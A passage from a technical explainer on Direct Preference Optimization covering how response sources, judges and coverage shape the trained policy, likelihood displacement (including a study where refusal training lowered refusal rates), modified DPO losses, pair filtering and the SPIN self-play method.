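When beta is 1 and the rejected samples come from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimal policy is exactly $W$. Pan and colleagues cite this case in arguing that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The argument is weak for ordinary training, where beta is often 0.1 or less. The optimal policy would then be far better or far worse than the human writers, depending on whether Pip was the best or the worst name.

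They also argue that the rejected source may matter little, because two rejected distributions that differ only where $W$ is small can give similar ratios. That is true if both stay well above $W$, but in the formula, at least, text that the rejected source rarely writes can matter enormously. Suppose the chosen source writes some response with probability 0.001. If the rejected source writes it with probability 0.1 or 0.01, the tenth power of the ratio is negligible. If the rejected source writes it with probability 0.0001, the ratio is 10 and its tenth power is ten billion.

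### When a judge picks the winner

The sources affect the optimum when they decide which response is chosen and which is rejected. If a Bradley–Terry judge decides instead, the sources determine how often $a$ and $b$ are compared, but not how often $a$ wins the comparison. The odds that $a$ wins are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ whichever source each response came from, and the optimum is the usual one, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. For the three equally good names, the judge would choose at random and the optimal policy would be the reference model itself.

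Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this independence from the source holds only if every response has some chance of appearing and the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. It also depends on the loss. The optimum of identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, depends on each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents, so the source matters even when the preferences fit that model.

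DPO behaves similarly if preferences run in a circle. Suppose judges usually prefer Luna to Milo, Milo to Pip, and Pip to Luna. No set of rewards can reproduce those choices, so DPO matches average win rates instead. If the source mostly writes Milo, Luna has a high average win rate. If the trained policy then supplies the next round of samples, it mostly writes Luna, which gives Pip a high average win rate, and the policy may never converge.

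Chen and colleagues derive a condition under which the policy keeps moving instead of settling. With three responses, beta at 0.1, a fixed uniform reference model and fully on-policy sampling, it is enough that the preferences form a circle in which each response beats the next 55% of the time. Taking half of the samples from a fixed uniform source makes the balanced policy stable again. It is less clear how often such circles arise. Chen and colleagues built preferences among four responses from human ratings in HelpSteer and found 118 circular cases and 4,924 with a strong consistent order. However, their method picked a random quality, such as helpfulness, for each comparison, which can itself create circles.

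### Coverage

Even with a Bradley–Terry judge, the optimum is independent of the source only if the data cover the relevant responses. Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues' paper states that if a good response never appears in the data, a gradient step leaves its probability unchanged. By their Proposition 4.2, a response that does appear gains probability if it beats its partners more often than the current implicit rewards predict, and loses probability if it beats them less often.

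The proof treats each response's log-ratio as independent of the others, but probabilities must sum to one, so the theorem can't be literally true. Suppose no pair contains Pip, and a training step with $s = 0.1$ favours Milo over Luna. Pip's probability still rises from 0.100 to about 0.103, or falls to about 0.097 if the step favours Luna over Milo.

The proof holds for logits in the list model, where missing responses keep the same odds against one another. Proposition 4.2 also gives the direction a logit moves, but a response whose logit rises slightly can still lose probability if the logit of a more likely response rises faster. The practical lesson still holds in a weaker form: the data provide no direct signal for raising a good missing response above a bad one. In a real network, shared parameters can still transfer some learning from similar text.

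*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* adds a measure of how good the coverage is. It describes each response by a vector of features and assumes that the policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector and $\theta$ holds the adjustable weights. The coverage coefficient of a sampling policy $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

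$$V(\pi^{*}) \preceq C\, V(\pi)$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the target policy, $V$ is the covariance of the features under a policy, and the inequality must hold in every direction of feature space. A larger $C$ means worse coverage. If the feature variance in some direction is four times as large under the target as under the sampler, $C$ is at least 4.

The coefficient $C$ improves as the sampler approaches the target. If the sampler's weights are within a distance $r$ of the target's, $C$ is at most $e^{2r}$, which is 403 for $r = 3$, 7.4 for $r = 1$ and 1.2 for $r = 0.1$. Fresh samples therefore help, because the first batch moves the policy closer to the target, and the closer policy generates more informative pairs, which move it closer still.

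A method that samples only from the initial policy needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to bring the weights within $\varepsilon$ of the target. On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger, where $R$ bounds the initial distance. With $R = 3$, $C = 400$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, the first method needs 40,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 1,400. But if the starting model almost never writes a good response, on-policy DPO still needs a first batch large enough to contain one. Another model's responses may then provide better coverage.

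The analysis assumes that both responses come from the current policy, that a Bradley–Terry judge labels them, and that the policy class contains the target policy. It doesn't apply when a response's source determines whether it is chosen or rejected, because changing the source then changes the optimum as well as the speed of learning. The analysis also assumes a fixed reference model. If each round of training used the previous policy as its reference, the policy after $K$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. With enough rounds, it would give only the highest-reward response.

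The paper also proposes taking half of the samples from a fixed distribution designed to spread over the feature space. In theory, two rounds of training are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the initial coverage. The design requires a calculation for every possible prompt, so it isn't yet practical for language models.

In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, Pythia-1.4B improved over five rounds of on-policy DPO, while a version trained for five epochs on the first round's samples leveled off early and then got worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and general chat prompts, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three epochs of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage. In the summarization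 test, the on-policy version trained on five times as many distinct pairs, and the test compared fresh and stale samples from the same model rather than the model's samples with responses from another source.

### The ideal source of rejected responses

The formula for fixed sources can also run backwards. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which rejected distribution would lead DPO to a given target policy $\pi^{*}$ if the chosen responses came from the reference model. Their answer is

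$$L(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^{*}(y)^{\beta}}$$

The rejected source should be more likely to write the responses that the target policy would write less often. A small difference is enough. To change the model's probabilities for Luna, Milo and Pip from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with beta at 0.1, the rejected source should write them with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, which are close to the model's original probabilities.

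If the chosen responses come from some other source $W$, the same algebra gives the ideal rejected source as $L \propto W\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^{*})^{\beta}$, which is close to $W$ when $\beta$ is small. For example, to make the policy match the human writers, the rejected names should come from a distribution of about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, which is almost the human one. If the rejected names are the model's own samples instead, training aims at a policy that picks Pip 99.6% of the time.

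Using the formula requires knowing the target policy in advance, so it isn't a practical recipe. It's also very sensitive to errors in the rejected distribution, which DPO magnifies along with the intended difference. Won and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic problem with 32 possible responses and beta set to 1, and DPO came closer to the target than four other losses did. But they designed the test to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics without showing that the formula works for language models.

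### Where the formulas fail

The theory assumes unlimited data, in which the same response appears many times on both sides. In a real dataset, most long responses appear once. If a response appears only as rejected, nothing in the data offsets the push against it, and the loss keeps falling as its probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a policy that assigns probability 0.1 to the chosen response and zero to the rejected one. This policy minimizes the DPO loss for that pair, although the remaining 0.9 could go to any other responses. No positive value of beta prevents this.

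Shared parameters cause a different failure, even with unlimited data and a perfect Bradley–Terry judge. The theory assumes that the policy can give each response any log-ratio, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest fit the network allows, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data.

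They construct a policy with one parameter and three responses, whose rewards are 3 (best), 2 (middling) and 1 (worst). All three start with equal probability, and raising the parameter makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all pairs compare the middling response with the worst, DPO correctly ranks the middling one higher, but the single parameter allows this only by making the best response less likely. With beta at 1, the probabilities become about 0.67 for the middling response, 0.09 for the best and 0.24 for the worst, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If all three comparisons were equally common, the best response would gain probability instead. The source determines how often each comparison appears, so it can affect the result even when a judge decides every pair.

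Real training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Pan and colleagues trained for two epochs with beta at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the chosen source gives a 300-token response an average probability of 0.7 per token and the rejected source, which is the reference model, gives it 0.5, the log of $W/L$ is about 101. With beta at 0.1, the response's log-ratio at the optimum is then about 1,010 higher than that of a response both sources write equally often. But the DPO weight $w$ on a pair is already below 1% when the gap between its two log-ratios reaches 46.

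The response's own log probability starts at about −208 and can't rise above zero, so most of a gap of 1,010 would have to come from other responses becoming less likely.

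## Why can the chosen response lose probability?

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log probability of the chosen responses.

The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In mathematics, almost any displacement is catastrophic because few responses are correct. Several groups had already found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks.

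The simplified list model rules out displacement, but in a real network the two responses share parameters. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again as the gradients of their log probabilities, a small step of size $s$ on one pair gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx s\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

The first term is the upward push on the chosen response. The second term, the overlap, is how much pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down. If the squared length of $g_c$ is 10, the chosen response gains $4s$ when the overlap is 6 and loses $3s$ when it is 13. The overlap can exceed the first term only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. The rejected gradient is more likely to be longer if the rejected response has more tokens or less probable ones.

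### Training on one prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a very simple setting. They used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and the model answers with one token whether it agrees. After one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

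| Model | Chosen / rejected | Chosen probability at the start | Chosen probability at its lowest | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 | 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 | 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 | 0.03 | None notable |
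| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The chosen token lost probability in every run. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, most of the gain went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of the gain went to tokens that meant the opposite. For example, training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

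### How "No" over "Never" becomes "Yes"

The chosen response can lose probability because of how a language model computes logits. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $v$. Every token $j$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding, $u_j$. The token's logit is the inner product $u_j \cdot v$. Researchers have found that unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, so tokens with related meanings tend to have related unembeddings.

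Suppose that training changes only the hidden embedding. A DPO step then moves it in the direction $u_c - u_r$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, and each token's logit changes by

$$\Delta z_j = s\; u_j \cdot (u_c - u_r)$$

The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembeddings align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings, and they need not resemble the chosen token. For example, subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of the meaning the two words share, which is disagreement.

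In a made-up example with two-number embeddings, the hidden embedding starts at (2, 6). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), so a step with $s = 1$ moves the hidden embedding to (3, 6).

| Token | Unembedding | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.49 |
| No | (−1, 1) | 4 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.02 |

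The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 2 to 3, as the loss requires. But "No" has lost more than a third of its probability, and "Yes" is now as likely as "No".

In practice, training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues derive the net effect for a single pair of tokens. The chosen token's log probability falls faster when $u_c \cdot u_r$ is larger and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with $u_c - u_r$. They also prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the chosen token never loses probability. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect under that restriction, so squeezing alone cannot explain displacement.

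### A score for pairs that are too alike

When responses have many tokens, their hidden embeddings can also overlap. When training changes the unembeddings for one context, the logits in a second context change in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' hidden embeddings. So if the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly, lowering the probability of tokens in the rejected response can also lower the probability of tokens in the chosen one.

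The exact formula gives each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how the model's predictions differ from the actual tokens. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive across models and datasets, and they replaced them all with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \Big(\sum_{k} v^{c}_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} v^{r}_{k'}\Big) - \Big\|\sum_{k} v^{c}_k\Big\|^2$$

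Here $v^c_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $v^r_{k'}$ is the hidden embedding from which it predicts token $k'$ of the rejected response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen sum. This is the one-step formula with its sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If the chosen sum is (3, 1), a rejected sum of (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, and a rejected sum of (1, 3) gives 6 − 10 = −4.

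To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public datasets of off-policy responses. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO separately on each. For every model on UltraFeedback, the score correctly ordered the groups by how much the probability of the chosen responses changed. That probability rose in the lowest-scoring group and fell a great deal in the highest-scoring one.

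Some of this success may be due to length. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response raises the score regardless of its content. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a length-normalized version of the score, which replaces each total with an average over the response's tokens.

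### When refusal training made models refuse less

The most worrying case of displacement comes from training on the model's own samples. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a reward model decided between them. The researchers then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

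Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Safety training often involves a tradeoff between refusals and helpfulness, but these models had no helpfulness data that could have lowered their refusal rates.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so for over 70% of them the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. These pairs resembled "No" against "Never", and training on them moved probability to the opposite answer, compliance with the request. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and training only on pairs of two non-refusals had a similar effect.

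They compared three ways of preventing the drop:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented it and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that, the rate fell again.
- Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.
- Replacing the pairs with SORRY-Bench's own "gold" responses, which came from a diverse set of other models and had human labels, avoided the problem as well. Under this training, the chosen responses gained probability.

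This is a reason not to assume that on-policy pairs are always safer, even though they looked like the cleanest combination in the simplified model, where two equally likely responses exchange probability only with each other. Two samples from one model can be so alike that they share most of their gradient, and a model that already behaves well most of the time generates many such pairs. The same risk arises in iterative DPO, because each round makes the model's samples more consistently good and so more similar.

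The gold responses don't show that off-policy pairs are safer either, because they differed from the models' samples in labels and contrast as well as source. Off-policy datasets also contain pairs of nearly identical responses. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both responses were "Female." and another in which the responses differed mainly in whether they described Dan as the protagonist. The successful filter kept on-policy pairs, favouring those with one refusal and one non-refusal.

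Developers can also create that contrast deliberately. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making safety pairs, both using the SFT model's ordinary response as the rejected one. When the chosen response was a human-written refusal, to which the model assigned very low probability, training made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the developers used a system prompt to make the model write the refusal itself, so that both responses came from the model but did opposite things.

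The refusal experiment also shows a limit of the one-step formula. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. With random labels, each response in a tied pair is equally likely to be the chosen one, and averaging the formula over the two labellings gives

$$\tfrac{s}{2}\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$$

which is never negative. The first step therefore can't lower the average chosen response in those pairs, and the fall must develop later. One plausible cause is that rejected responses have longer gradients once training has made them less likely. The KL divergence also limits how far the log-ratios of a model's own samples can rise on average, which some researchers cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* treat as the main explanation.

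### Other explanations

Tajwar and colleagues suggested that displacement occurs because a model has too little capacity to fit all its training pairs. Llama-3-8B has ample capacity to fit one pair of single-token responses, yet the probability of its chosen token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Displacement can therefore occur without limited capacity, although Tajwar and colleagues found that larger datasets made displacement worse.

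Another proposal, from Arka Pal and colleagues, is that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one response into the other. They showed that such pairs can cause displacement in controlled settings. In the tests on UltraFeedback, however, edit distance did not predict which groups of pairs would show displacement, and chosen responses gained probability on average at almost every level of edit distance. An inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings failed in the same way. The model's internal representation of the whole response was a much better predictor.

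Others suggested that the SFT phase causes the drop. If SFT has already made the chosen responses likely, their probability can fall much further than it can rise. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without SFT, so SFT is not a necessary cause. It could still make the problem worse, because training on the chosen response shrinks its gradient, which weakens the upward push in the one-step formula. Ren and Sutherland found that probabilities fell faster during DPO after longer SFT.

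The remaining explanation is interference between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same rule as Pan and colleagues: a response gains probability if it wins more often than the policy predicts. In a dataset with one pair, the chosen response has won 100% of its comparisons and the starting policy predicts 50%, so its probability should rise. In the paper's experiments, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and hardly changed most others. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained noticeably. One step on a batch of pairs, however, lowered the probability of many chosen responses.

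Kim and colleagues attribute this to semantic correlations, through which an update for one response also affects others with related meanings. Their theorem leaves out such effects, so the argument depends on their experiment. The experiment clearly shows interference, but it varied the number of pairs and not their similarity, so it is weaker evidence that semantic correlation is the cause.

Razin and colleagues give a formula for interference when every response is a single token. Suppose the chosen token for prompt $x$ is $c$, and another prompt has chosen token $c'$ and rejected token $r'$. The second pair changes the log probability of $c$ in proportion to

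$$\big(\mathbb{1}[c = c'] - \mathbb{1}[c = r'] + \pi(r' \mid x) - \pi(c' \mid x)\big)\; v \cdot v'$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the hidden embeddings of the two prompts. The first two terms are unsurprising, since $c$ gains if it is also chosen elsewhere and loses if it is rejected elsewhere. But $c$ can also lose to a pair that doesn't include it. If $c$ is "Yes" and the other pair prefers "Sure" to "Never", and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 on prompt $x$, the bracket is −0.25. As long as the hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, "Yes" becomes less likely.

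One pair was enough for displacement in one study but not in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues took a single step, whereas Razin and colleagues followed whole training runs and recorded the lowest point. Pairs also differ in overlap. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes in a normal run with thousands of pairs.

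### What the loss leaves open

These mechanisms lower the chosen response's probability, and the loss does little to raise it again because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. Once the gap is wide and $w$ has shrunk, almost nothing pushes the chosen response's probability back up. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) links this underdetermination to a problem it calls valley collapse, in which text that was already unlikely becomes drastically less likely.

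Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They show that the same loss results if the penalty for moving away from the reference model counts only responses in the training data. Under that weaker penalty, if some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the training responses, the optimal policy gives every training response at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. The bound is $1/e$ because the function behind the KL divergence is $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of new to old probability, and this function is lowest at $t = 1/e$.

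The argument shows that DPO's loss allows the probability of every training response to fall sharply, but not that training must cause this, because the loss is equally compatible with the full penalty, under which good responses gain probability.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss, but they tested most of these changes only on fixed sets of off-policy pairs. The clearest harm from displacement occurred with on-policy pairs.

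The simplest change adds an SFT term with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

This is the only loss change here that has been tested in the on-policy refusal experiment, where it stopped the drop. However, $\alpha$ is hard to set. DPO pushes the chosen response up with strength $\beta w$, which starts at 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term is 20 times as strong at the start, and the ratio grows as $w$ shrinks. *Rethinking DPO* reports training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses. Adding the SFT term pushed it toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference, which suggests memorization, though few developers would train for that long.

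DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r) - \lambda \max(0, -h(y_c))\,]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the 100-epoch run, the chosen responses rose modestly and the model stayed near the reference. But the penalty disappears once the chosen response is back at its starting point, and the loss can still approach zero by making the rejected response ever less likely. In a toy problem with four responses per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response from falling but barely raised it, and some responses outside the training pairs gained.

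*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

Even if the policy never writes the rejected response, the mixture assigns it at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. For a single pair, the loss can therefore be below its starting value only if the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which is half when $\lambda = 0.5$. This guarantee doesn't extend to a full dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

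The mixture also weakens the push on the rejected response. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same $w$, that push starts at half of DPO's strength and drops to about 9% of DPO's strength once the response is a tenth as likely as at the start. This should reduce squeezing too, because Bounded-DPO pushes down less on text that is already becoming unlikely.

The table compares the four losses on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the training pairs were off-policy. They came from UltraFeedback for the IFEval results and from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, for the GSM8K results.

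| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but by small margins. Each number comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could explain a gap of 1.5 points. The other two changes each did worse than plain DPO in one column, even though both protect the chosen response's probability.

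DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. Near the start of training, this changes the one-step formula to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx s\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - f\, g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

In the earlier example with a squared length of 10 and an overlap of 13, setting $f$ to 0.75 turns a loss of $3s$ into a gain of $0.25s$. Yang and colleagues found that the overlap for Llama 3-8B after SFT was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so the method should help in most cases. For the other pairs, weakening the push on the rejected response makes the chosen one gain less.

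Their theorem also predicts a drawback: a smaller $f$ usually narrows the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. Experiments with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on two off-policy datasets confirmed the trade-off. Models trained with DPO-Shift on UltraFeedback beat those trained with DPO in head-to-head comparisons.

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) addresses underdetermination. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regularizer that doesn't. Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled responses, so it doesn't penalize a drop in probability that they all share. PRO adds one artificial "hyper response" that stands for every response outside the data. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so calculating it takes almost no compute. In the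 version for preference pairs, the loss treats each comparison between a labelled response and the hyper response as a tie.

Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response, which covers everything else, has a probability close to 1 both before and after training. Its log-ratio is therefore close to zero, and a tie with it pulls each labelled response's log-ratio toward zero as well. However, PRO can't control how probability moves among the unseen responses, so good ones could still lose probability to bad ones.

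Guo and colleagues tested PRO on off-policy pairs. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed nearly constant. With a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback and the best beta for each method, PRO scored 20.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.4%. The difference was much larger on IFEval, 29.0 against 19.2, but DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions.

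In 2026, Pipano and colleagues proposed SquaredPO, which replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that is lowest when a response's probability hasn't changed. If $t$ is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, the implicit reward becomes $\beta \log t / t$ instead of $\beta \log t$. Halving the chosen response's probability lowers its implicit reward twice as much as under DPO.

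Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on a fixed dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, so the preference pairs were off-policy. GPT-4 compared summaries written after training with the starting model's summaries.

| Epochs | Win rate of SquaredPO | Win rate of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

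The new loss prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved the model, perhaps because two features of its formula keep the policy close to the reference model. First, lowering a rejected response's log probability by 5 changes its implicit reward by about $742\beta$, compared with $5\beta$ under DPO, so a small movement is enough to satisfy the loss. Second, the chosen response's reward peaks when that response is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as at the start, and then declines. The loss may therefore have prevented the damage as much by limiting how far the policy moves as by protecting the chosen response. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

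*ACPO* (2026) takes a similar approach for vision-language models. It tries to counter displacement with constraints that treat the chosen and rejected responses differently.

### Filtering pairs instead

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and does not change the loss. Computing CHES scores takes one pass through the data and no training. On the on-policy refusal pairs, filtering worked better than adding an SFT term, but it had to discard at least 85% of the pairs to succeed. Razin and colleagues used off-policy pairs to check that the score predicts displacement, and they leave open whether filtering improves general instruction-following.

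Discarding similar pairs could also waste information, because the difference between a good answer and a nearly identical one with a single mistake may be what a model needs to learn. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs unsuited to a DPO-style loss may still carry useful local information. Zeroth-order methods make small changes to a model's parameters and compare the results instead of computing a gradient. The paper counts a change as favourable if it raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, which is a stricter test than widening the gap between them.

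Training can also protect the chosen response too much. DPO has improved many models at general instruction-following despite displacement, which suggests that the displacement was often benign. After one epoch on the Reddit summaries, DPO had lowered the chosen responses' probability more than SquaredPO had, yet its win rate was about the same. A fall in the chosen response's probability is a reason to check what the model now writes instead.

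## What happens when the model's own samples always lose?

The easiest way to make preference pairs is to pair a good answer from a human or a stronger model with an answer from the model being trained. This requires no judge, because the good answer is always labeled chosen and the model's own answer is always labeled rejected. A developer with an SFT dataset already has the chosen answers and only needs to sample the rejected ones from the model, using the same prompts.

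### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned this idea into a method called SPIN. They describe it as a game in which an old version of the model tries to write answers that could pass for the dataset's, and a new version learns to tell the two apart. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts in an SFT dataset and then trains on

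$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{data}} \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_{\text{data}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_{\text{own}} \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the model from the start of the round as the reference model. The newly trained model then generates the rejected responses for the next round.

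Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training stops naturally when the model's distribution matches the dataset's. At that point, a pair with response $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected is exactly as common as the reverse. Suppose the model then raises $a$'s implicit reward above $b$'s by 1. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on pairs where $a$ wins but rises to 1.31 on pairs where $b$ wins, so the average rises to 0.81. Average loss is therefore lowest when the model doesn't change. This means the dataset restricts how far the model can improve, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

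The experiments started from a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The paper calls the chosen responses human data, but OpenAI models wrote UltraChat, so the chosen response always came from a stronger model than the rejected one. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the scores on three of them: GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

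| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| One more epoch of SFT instead | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |

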